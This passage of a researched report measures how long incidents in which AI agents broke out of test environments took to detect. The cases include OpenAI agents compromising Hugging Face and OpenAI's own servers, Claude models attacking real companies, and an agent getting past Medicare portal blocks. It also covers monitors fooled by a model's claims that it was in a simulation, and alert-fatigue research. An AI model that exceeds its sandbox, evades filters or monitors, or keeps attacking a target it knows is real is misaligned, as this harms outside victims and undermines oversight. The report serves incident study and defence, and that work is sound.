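| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the server fails | OpenAI's security staff |
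| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | – |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again | Nobody |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's data first reaches the agents | Nobody |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last known action by the agents against Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert fires at OpenAI | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
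| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to shut down the test | Responders at OpenAI |
| 20 July | The companies find that they are investigating the same incident | Both companies |

OpenAI's alert came 11 days, 11 hours and 57 minutes after the agents reached the public internet, and 8 days, 7 hours and 25 minutes after Hugging Face's data first leaked.

For the first 76 hours, the agents were on the internet but had not yet obtained any of Hugging Face's internal data. They gathered passwords and access keys that people had carelessly published, and took over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, which they used as a base. An alert during those three days could have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have raised one in time.

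Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private collections of its source code. They took less than 13 hours to go from one machine to administrator rights over several groups of machines, whereas Mandiant's red teams need five to seven days to reach their objectives. The two goals aren't strictly comparable, but the agents were fast enough for a weekend's delay to matter.

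The companies' timelines differ by several hours in places. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, the agents were running commands with full control of their outside base from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first command there at 08:30 and the first full control at 11:34. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that base, so it may have seen activity that OpenAI could not confirm. The difference barely affects intervals of a week or more, but it is a reason to doubt times given to the minute.

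### How Hugging Face noticed

The data began to leak early on a Saturday. Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its telemetry, and credits this system with discovering the intrusion by connecting signals from different places.

According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were not given the priority they should have had, and nobody connected them while the attack was running. This is compatible with the earlier account if the software produced separate warnings over the weekend and the connection was made only near the end. Hugging Face also announced on 16 July that it had improved its alerting so that a serious signal would call a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that this had not happened on the previous weekend.

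The disclosure of Thursday 16 July gives no time for the first alert and places the detection only "earlier this week". If the week began on Monday, Hugging Face recognised the intrusion on 13 July or later. It must have done so before 14:14 that Monday, because noze reports that the last recovered action, at that time, came after the security team had cut network access. Recognition therefore took between about 43 and 58 hours from the first leak. If the week began on Sunday, the lower figure drops to about 19 hours. The first signal must have come before Hugging Face recognised the intrusion, perhaps long before.

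This delay was short compared with Mandiant's median of about nine days for breaches that victims discovered themselves. But the agents did a lot in that time. Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 of their actions, the first on 9 July. Going by noze's daily counts, the agents carried out 94 per cent of these before Monday.

Hugging Face's response was only part of what ended the attack. The number of recovered actions had already fallen by about half, from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. Cutting the network shut out the rest. If all the runs had continued at Saturday's pace, they might have done far more damage before a response on Monday.

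Damage to Hugging Face's customers was small, probably because of what the agents were looking for. According to the summary quoted by Schneier, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. An intruder with the same access who wanted customer data would have had about two days to take it.

Hugging Face still had to find out who had attacked it. Its staff first asked commercial AI models to analyse the intruder's commands, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran a freely downloadable model on their own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work they thought would normally take days. The agents had encrypted what they took, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the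 rest after reproducing the encryption key.

By 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model had powered the system. It guessed that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody could download. It did not mention the possibility of an internal test at a well-known developer.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

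At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual requests from accounts that belonged to the package server. The requests came from agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and had begun to break into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. These were not the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. That attack had ended almost six days earlier and had not triggered any alert that led OpenAI to discover it. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, the company might have had to wait for Hugging Face's investigators to trace the attack back to it.

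Some of the damage on 19 July resulted from the earlier delay. On 13 July, agents had stolen a key that let them issue themselves administrator passes for the package server. OpenAI hadn't noticed, so the key still worked. Agents running a different model found it among files the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the server.

Responders began to stop the test at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Before then, at 14:43, agents stole passes that let them read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 15:59 they gained root access, meaning full control, on a host machine outside their sandbox. At 17:34 an agent captured the flag it had been set to find.

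OpenAI does not say when a person first looked at the alert, so it is impossible to tell how much of those hours went on waiting, investigating and deciding. The first human action with a stated time is the shutdown. The alert fired at about five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also fallen on a weekend, as had most of the attack on Hugging Face. That may be a coincidence, but fewer people are likely to be on duty at weekends.

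Containment took ten days from the alert. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They also blocked new runs of the test that day. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but it found another copy still running and stopped it on 29 July.

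### The match on 20 July

Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Reuters, 24 July) that OpenAI realised it was responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI's later report gives the same order of events. While examining the break-in to their own systems, OpenAI's responders found an account at an outside storage service where the agents had kept stolen material. The files included access credentials for Hugging Face, and OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July so that it could cancel them.

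Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected, as part of its own response to the intrusion. The collected credentials were therefore the ones that Hugging Face's attacker had taken. Hugging Face added that its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. Within a day, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

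Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke. Satter and colleagues put it on or around 20 July, citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people. OpenAI says it first made contact on 17 July, when it asked as a customer whether the intrusion had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists that enquiry under 16 July. Wolf may have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's agents, since a customer's enquiry may not have reached him. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained inaccuracies but didn't identify any.

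If OpenAI's date is right, the companies were in contact for three days while each had part of the evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the attack. OpenAI had seen its own agents take over a server two weeks earlier, and had now read that autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, although it isn't clear when its investigators found the name or whether they could have recognised it. If the companies had compared technical details on 17 July, they might have found the connection, and OpenAI might have shut down the test before 19 July. This would not have affected the attack on Hugging Face, which had already ended.

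### Where the time went

The delays look very different for the two companies.

| Stage | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 11 July, 04:38: first leak of data | 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the public internet |
| First signal | During the attack, at an unknown hour | 11.5 days after onset |
| Recognition | At most 58 hours after onset | Within 5 h 34 min of the alert for the break-in to its own systems; on 20 July for the attack on Hugging Face |
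| Attribution | 20 July, about a week after the attack ended | 20 July, 12 to 36 hours after the alert |
| Notification | Police and public by 16 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, public on 21 July |
| Containment | By 13 July, 14:14 | Shutdown from 19 July, 17:37; last model copy stopped on 29 July |

At OpenAI, 98 per cent of the time between the agents' arrival on the internet and the start of the shutdown passed before the alert. Faster decisions after the alert could have saved a few hours out of nearly twelve days, but it was during those hours that the agents read the secrets and took over the host machine.

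Hugging Face's week-long delay in identifying the attacker did not prolong the intrusion, because it contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. But the delay left OpenAI uninformed while the same test continued, so it was also part of OpenAI's detection delay.

The 98 per cent also depends on treating 8 July as the start. That date is strictly correct, because OpenAI had closed the earlier break-in and the agents needed a new way out. But the test was the same, and the agents were again using the package server to cooperate and get past its restrictions. If the incident began on 26 June, the first signal came within about a day, and OpenAI took more than three weeks after that to understand what its agents were doing. In that case, OpenAI had enough information by 27 June but failed to recognise what it meant. This explanation fits the evidence better than a lack of alerts, because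 responders had already found the message board and traced it to the test that OpenAI restarted on 7 July.

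## How long did other incidents involving AI systems take to come to light?

The intrusion into Hugging Face prompted AI developers to search their old logs, where they found incidents they had overlooked for months. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal in June. Anthropic discovered four break-ins, the oldest from January. Both companies already had detailed records of what their models had done, but nobody had searched those records for break-ins.

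| Incident | Onset | First signal | Recognition by the developer | Who noticed | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign run with Claude | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days of the first signal | Anthropic, watching how customers used its model | During those ten days | November 2025 |
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | Unknown | 25 May 2026 | OpenAI, by unknown means | Unknown | 16 September 2026 |
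| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | During the run, in its log | August | Anthropic, gathering old logs for outside investigators | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three break-ins by other Claude models | April or later | During the runs, in their logs | 24 July | Anthropic, searching old logs | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July |
| Break-ins by Google's Gemini during tests | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Around 19 September |
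| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | 18 June, in the agent's log | 11 or 12 August | OpenAI, searching old logs | 10 September | 23 September |
| OpenAI agent in a New South Wales parks database | June | June, in the agent's log | 29 September | OpenAI, searching old logs | 1 October | 2 October |
| Meta's incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Weeks before publication, according to staff | OpenAI staff and, separately, outside researchers | Unknown | 4 September |
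| OpenAI agent gets past a network filter | 20 September | Unknown | By 25 September | OpenAI, by unknown means | Unknown | By 25 September |

### Anthropic's search

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its staff searched the records of 141,006 test runs. They found suspicious ones on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three break-ins, the earliest of which had happened in April, 85 to 114 days before they found it.

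All three happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left it with access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program that ran on 15 computers belonging to strangers.

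Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In each, it eventually wrote in plain English that the target was real, then continued the attack. The research model reached the same conclusion and stopped. Anyone reading those passages in the logs at the time would have had good reason to raise an alarm.

Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the break-ins, and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

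The first search missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January. The search had relied on an AI agent to pick out the relevant runs, and the agent overlooked a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while compiling records for METR to examine, and published the case on 9 September. The break-in had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

The model in that case was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, it accidentally made its target unreachable, concluded that the task was impossible and tried to abort it, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. It tried to quit seven more times. Then it found a route to a stranger's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found there, and read one person's private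 information. The run ended only when the model used up its text allowance. An alert for repeated failed attempts to quit could have prompted someone to check the run before the break-in.

After this discovery, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records (about 2 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

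This is much better evidence than the first search gave, but a model did the reading, and it can be misled. Anthropic separately tested a monitor that reviews models' written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. The wider search did catch that case, so it didn't make the same mistake, but the incidents it found can't show which ones it missed.

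### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In June, an internal OpenAI model was answering research questions as part of its training and evaluation, including one about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The website refused some of the model's requests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the model got around repeated blocks and reached files that were not public.

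The most detailed timeline comes from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* goes through them day by day. The break-in happened around 4 or 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* dates the discovery to 11 August, which may be the same moment in an American time zone. OpenAI therefore took about 54 days to recognise the break-in.

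OpenAI then waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. The email came just under 83 days after the break-in. The usual figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Its staff opened the email about 35 hours after it arrived, began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. They took the website offline at six that evening, 88.5 days after the break-in. OpenAI took 61 per cent of that time to discover the break-in and another 33 per cent to send the email, and the agency took the remaining 6 per cent to respond. The flaw was open throughout, although there is no evidence that the agent came back.

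According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited a month because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He said it now thought it better to warn them with partial information. Even after the wait, the email got an important fact wrong. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys), but its later statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among what the model retrieved. In the meantime, Services Australia had rated the incident as low impact, and a briefing for its minister had repeated that there was no evidence of access to credentials.

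Kwon also agreed that without the email the break-in "might not have been discovered". In September, Services Australia staff checked OpenAI's account against the agency's own logs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public in New York on 23 September and said an investigation would look at why government systems had failed to detect it.

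OpenAI's review also found that its agents had approached three other Australian health and crime-statistics bodies in ways it had not intended. Some of these events may not count as incidents. Hundreds of agents tried different tactics at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare for almost a week, according to reporting by the broadcaster ABC, cited by Cybernews. But they failed to get past the access controls, and the data they did collect appears to have been public. Australia's deputy prime minister called the interactions "entirely normal". The time to detect such an event depends on whether anyone would have considered it an incident.

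### A notification within 48 hours

At the same hearing, Kwon described a much faster case. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that this monitoring enabled the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

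An agent collected unpublished fire statistics from a database of an Australian state's National Parks and Wildlife Service. The state government believes this happened in June. Cybernews reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in on Tuesday 29 September, which would be 91 to 120 days later. Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026) confirms that OpenAI told the state government on Thursday 1 October.

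OpenAI found this case in its wider investigation of past activity, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, which carries a report by the American network ABC News. Live monitoring therefore can't have discovered it, either. The wait between discovery and notification was two days, down from 29 in the Medicare case, but the time to discovery was longer.

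### Which discoveries followed from July

All four of Anthropic's break-ins came to light because of the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic started its search in response to OpenAI's announcement, and it found the January case while preparing for an outside review of the first three. The intrusion also led to the discovery of the Australian breaches. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found them while reviewing training incidents after the attack.

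This makes their detection times less informative than they seem, because they measure how long the two companies went without looking. When a company searches all its records at once, each incident it finds has gone unnoticed for the time between the incident and the search. The January break-in took longer to discover than the April one mainly because it happened earlier, and nothing suggests that it was harder to detect. If Hugging Face had not noticed its intruder in July, all these intervals would probably have been longer.

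OpenAI had discovered some incidents before July. On 16 September it published six reports of models doing things nobody had intended, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the date it discovered each one. It discovered at least two on 25 May. In one, a model used an access key somebody had left exposed online. In the other, a model that needed to cite a source uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. The second appears to be the incident that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* places in October 2025, in which case OpenAI took about seven months to find it. Discovering at least two cases on one day suggests that OpenAI was already reviewing old records in May, when one of its teams also noticed agents using the package server as a message board.

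In the German wiki incident, the long delay may have come between OpenAI recognizing the problem and making it public. A group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts on the little-known site DSEwiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were sharing answers to a research task. OpenAI confirmed the story only after Reuters reported it in early September. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on staff, but did not say when it had learned of the matter. If the employees are right, the outsiders' work forced OpenAI to disclose the incident but did not help it notice the posts sooner.

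Very little is known about the timing of the incidents at Google and Meta. The only date for the Gemini break-ins comes from a short item in the Ukrainian outlet BZH Life, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, which says the model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. The item also calls this the first known case of its kind, although Claude had done much the same in January, so the date needs better support. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* confirms that Gemini hacked several systems and adds that it guessed login details to do so. The Indian Express says only that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported their incidents months after they happened. It is unknown whether Google, Meta or Moonshot AI was searching for incidents because of what happened in July.

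### Incidents caught quickly

The fastest response in any of these cases came from PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. When Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious program there, PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. Automatic checks make sense for PyPI because strangers upload code there that other people's computers will run. The systems could also delete the program before anyone found out who had written it or why.

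Fifteen computers ran the program in the hour before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 stole credentials from that machine and used them to get further into the company's systems. The removal did not lead anyone to the cause, and Anthropic learned that its model was responsible only from the search in July.

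The espionage campaign is the clearest case of a developer noticing misuse while it was going on. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic had spotted suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days banning accounts and warning victims. The intruders were using Anthropic's public service, which the company routinely checks for abuse, whereas in its own tests in 2026 the model had been told to hack. The ten days cover only the investigation, and we can't tell how long Anthropic took to notice the campaign without knowing when it started.

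OpenAI's incident of 20 September also came to light quickly. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to restrict its network access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had made the incident public by 25 September, so discovery took five days at most. The real-time alarm that Kwon described is meant to detect this behaviour and may have caught it.

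Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it had a reason to watch what the model did online. Without the date of the test, the time to detection can't be compared with that of the other incidents.

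### How far these cases can be trusted

The table's ten rows are too few for a meaningful average and are not a fair sample. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age, but dates are public for only a handful. Companies also choose what to publish and when. The six reports of 16 September left out the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had known about for a month. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's rules put cases affecting outsiders on a separate "Slow Track". OpenAI warned that the six reports do not reflect how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

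Very quick discoveries are probably missing as well, because a company that stops an agent before it reaches anyone else's computer has little to disclose. OpenAI did describe something like this in a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi, where an internal model built to work for very long periods showed unwanted behaviour while only a few people were using it under supervision. Undiscovered incidents are also missing, as they are in Mandiant's data.

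The developers are also the source of most of the dates. Outsiders can sometimes check when an incident began, as Services Australia could with its own logs, but only people inside a company can say when it first understood what had happened. A later date for that understanding makes the company look slower to notice and faster to tell others, and most of the anger in Australia has been about the wait before telling others. The 29 days in the Medicare case are based on an entry in OpenAI's own records. METR may be able to check Anthropic's dates, because its agreement with the company lets it read records from outside the period of the four break-ins and question employees about confidential matters.

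Even so, the cases show that a developer can hold a complete record of its model breaking into someone's computers and not notice for months. Errors of a few weeks in the dates would not change that. Hugging Face discovered its own intruder, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not. Victims found 52 per cent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, but four organisations are far too few to compare rates, and a victim that finds an intruder may never learn that it was an AI agent.

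OpenAI is still finding more cases in its search of about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025. Around the time of the hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search. Any incident from November 2025 that came to light after the hearing would have gone unnoticed for more than ten months. The average detection time in the public record may therefore rise for a while, even if OpenAI now notices new incidents within days.

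## Why do warning signs go unrecognised after they have been recorded?

OpenAI and Anthropic found most of their overlooked incidents in logs they had held for months. Discovery can be late because no system recorded a usable sign of the incident, which lengthens the wait for the first signal (d₁). It can also be late because a system recorded a usable sign but nobody understood it, which lengthens the wait for recognition (d₂).

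In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois. They compared alerts from its network monitor between 2018 and 2022 with the centre's reports on 11 successful attacks in those years. Four of the attacks could not be detected from the alerts. In another, in November 2021, an intruder got into a database server at 3.42 in the morning through an account that had no password. The break-in set off no alert, but two minutes later the intruder began scanning other computers from the server, which set off alerts. By the time an analyst recognised the attack at 7.11, the monitor had raised 1,101 alerts.

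Missing signals call for more telemetry or new detection rules, but new rules can make matters worse if people are misreading the signals they already have, because the same people have to read the extra alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules at a security centre, found that rules matching a general feature of malicious behaviour add significantly to analysts' workload. Security teams write such rules because they believe they catch more attacks. Teams also silence noisy rules by adding exceptions, which accumulate and persist, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). If an exception is too broad, it also hides signals that analysts might otherwise have recognised.

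### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector catches 99 per cent of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It then raises 9.9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alerts are real.

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when harmless events far outnumber hostile ones. Suppose there are 100,000 harmless events for every hostile one, and the detector flags one harmless event in 1,000. It then raises about 100 false alarms for every hostile event. For half of its alerts to be real, it could flag only about one harmless event in 100,000. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, thinks the field still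 lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

Requiring two independent signals before raising an alert has much the same effect. The system then raises an alert for 0.99 × 0.99 of the hostile events, or 9.8 of the 10, and for 0.001 × 0.001 of the others, or about one a day. More than 90 per cent of alerts are therefore real.

But signals are often not independent. An employee who travels abroad with a new laptop may set off one rule about unusual locations and another about unknown devices, and both alerts are false for the same reason. The table shows what happens as this overlap grows, assuming the signals still detect hostile events independently.

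| Chance that the second signal repeats the first one's false alert | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 9.8 | 91% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.8 | 49% |
| 10% | 100 | 9.8 | 9% |
| 50% | 500 | 9.8 | 2% |

Assuming that 99 per cent of attacks are caught is also optimistic. At the supercomputing centre, the network alerts could reveal 7 of the 11 attacks, or 64 per cent. If two independent signals each caught 64 per cent of hostile events, requiring both would catch only about four of the 10.

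Many security teams use a less strict method called risk-based alerting. They score the alerts about each machine or user together and investigate the highest scores first. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic mean little separately, but on one computer in one day they may mean that someone is stealing data. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on eight sets of alerts. One of its scoring methods counts how many different detection rules fired, because a harmless fault can set off thousands of alerts, but usually from only one or two rules.

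The best combination ranked a true alert above a false one 92 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72 per cent for the severity labels that come with the rules. In a queue with 1,000 false alerts, an analyst would read about 80 of them before reaching a typical true one, instead of 280. Most of the alerts came from test networks with staged attacks, so the gain in a real company could be smaller.

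### Alert volumes and working hours

The supercomputing centre's monitor raised about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and 25,000 a day from December 2020. In the later period, software dealt with 45 per cent of them automatically, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. The centre's network is unusually open to outsiders and attracts many scans, which raise the count. But the full number was higher still, because Yang and colleagues had no access to alerts from the centre's other security tools.

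At least 49 per cent of the later alerts were correct but unimportant, for instance because they concerned a weakness in a machine about to be retired. Another 27 per cent came from failed attacks. Only 1,114 out of 14.4 million, or fewer than 0.01 per cent, came from successful attacks. The break-in to the database server seems to account for 1,101 of those, which would leave 13 for any other successful attacks in those 20 months.

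*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether a high rate of false alerts makes people worse at spotting real ones. In the experiment, 51 volunteers at an American university each judged 50 simulated alerts about suspicious logins. Half of the alerts were false for one group and 86 per cent for the other. Both groups caught about 85 per cent of the real attacks, but the group with more false alerts took about 40 per cent longer. Only a third of the alerts that group passed on were real, compared with 80 per cent in the other group.

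Most of that last difference follows arithmetically from the proportion of false alerts. If the first group had faced 43 false alerts and 7 real ones and made mistakes at the same rate, its figure would have fallen from 80 to about 40 per cent. So the main effect of false alerts in this experiment was lost time. But the experiment lasted less than an hour, and real teams face a much higher share of false alerts. An earlier experiment with phishing emails did find that people missed more attacks when 99 per cent of the messages were harmless.

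The second group needed 21 seconds per alert, with all the information on one screen. At that speed, each of the centre's nine staff would have to work nine hours a day, seven days a week, to look once at every alert the software left for them.

Good figures on how many alerts nobody investigates are hard to find. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which no analyst reaches a decision, but it relies on industry reports for the growing backlogs it describes.

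The evidence on nights and weekends is better, though it all comes from the supercomputing centre. Attacks there began fairly evenly through the week, with slightly more on Saturdays, and more began outside working hours than within them. Staff discovered the most on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays, usually during working hours and most often between 8 and 10 in the morning. The centre has someone on duty around the clock, so staffing alone did not remove this pattern. These findings rest on about 90 attacks with known hours over two decades. Even so, the centre's small team detected 66 per cent of its attacks on the day they began, despite having far too many alerts.

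### The Target breach of 2013

In late 2013, criminals stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and the personal information of up to 70 million customers from the US retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press reports, expert analyses and testimony.

The intruders entered Target's network on 12 November, apparently with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and put software on the tills to copy card numbers. Around 28 November, Target's antivirus program detected malicious behaviour on a server. On 30 November the intruders installed a program there to send the stolen data out, and a second security product, made by FireEye, raised an urgent alert. It raised more alerts when they updated the program on 2 and 3 December. Target's security team did not react to any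 of these warnings. The company learned of the breach from the US Department of Justice on 12 December.

The first signal therefore came about 16 days after the break-in, and recognition took two more weeks. The second delay was the harmful one, because the first FireEye alerts arrived before any card data had left the network, according to press reporting that Schneier quotes in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*.

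FireEye's product could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's team had turned that function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) reproduces a Reuters story in which experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same. The product was known for mistaking harmless data for malware, and automatic deletion could halt a company's email and web traffic. Staff at Neiman Marcus, another retailer, ignored almost 60,000 alarms during a breach because they took them for false positives.

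The alert at Target had the generic name "malware.binary". The Senate staff thought the security team might have dismissed it as a false positive if the system raised alarms often, but they didn't know how many it raised. Without that number, we can't tell whether the team was careless or had too many alerts to read.

### What makes AI incidents easy to misread

In the example of a million events, a hostile event is 990 times as likely as a harmless one to set off the detector, so an alert is informative even though most alerts are false. In a test of hacking ability, well-behaved agents also scan machines and try stolen passwords, because that is their task. If 90 per cent of well-behaved runs set off the same detector, an agent that has left the test is only 1.1 times as likely as a well-behaved one to set it off, and an alert is almost no evidence that an agent has left the test. OpenAI's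 on-call staff were in roughly this position when they advised against stopping the test on 27 June.

Responders can still recognise an attack on a machine outside the exercise by its target, but only if they know which machines belong to the exercise. Anthropic's staff thought their tests were offline, so they could easily have taken a real company's address in a log for a fictional one. Responders can also mistake a test for a real attack. The most persistent "attacker" at the supercomputing centre, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up as a test and never documented.

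Agents also work in many small steps, most of which look harmless. An agent that writes software routinely installs packages, saves files to a shared server and reads what others have left there. OpenAI's agents used such actions to build their message board. Hugging Face gave its alerts too low a priority, perhaps partly because each one seemed minor on its own.

Risk-based alerting is meant for this problem, but it depends on knowing which actions belong together. Uetz and colleagues group alerts by machine or user. OpenAI's agents shared one password for the package server, so hundreds of them could have looked like a single busy user. If agents instead divide an attack among separate accounts, each account may score too low for anyone to look at it.

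Strange behaviour may also fall outside every team's responsibilities. A researcher who sees agents leaving each other notes may consider it an interesting habit of the model, while a security analyst may see only test traffic. That may be why the leaders of incident response had not heard about OpenAI's message board by early July. Even ordinary attacks often take more than one person's knowledge to investigate. At the supercomputing centre, 65 per cent of the attacks with recorded investigators took at least two analysts, and some required help from network administrators elsewhere.

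### Triage by language model

A language model can read alerts at any hour and connect entries from different logs, as Hugging Face says its own did in July. Cadet, Koh and colleagues tested eight models under controlled conditions in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026).

A single incident can fill millions of log entries, too many for a model to process. In one system, fixed queries first search the logs for suspicious patterns and condense the results into short summaries. For each question, the software then retrieves the seven summaries closest to it in meaning. The model answers from these and must cite the ones it used.

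The first test covered 17 malware infections from public training exercises, with 129 questions such as which computer was infected and which outside servers controlled it. The second was a staged attack on a Windows network lasting about 15 minutes. Cadet and colleagues divided it into three windows of about five minutes and asked the model to list the attacker's steps in each, 26 in all.

| Model | Correct answers found, malware cases | Steps found, staged attack | Average time per malware case |
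|---|---|---|---|
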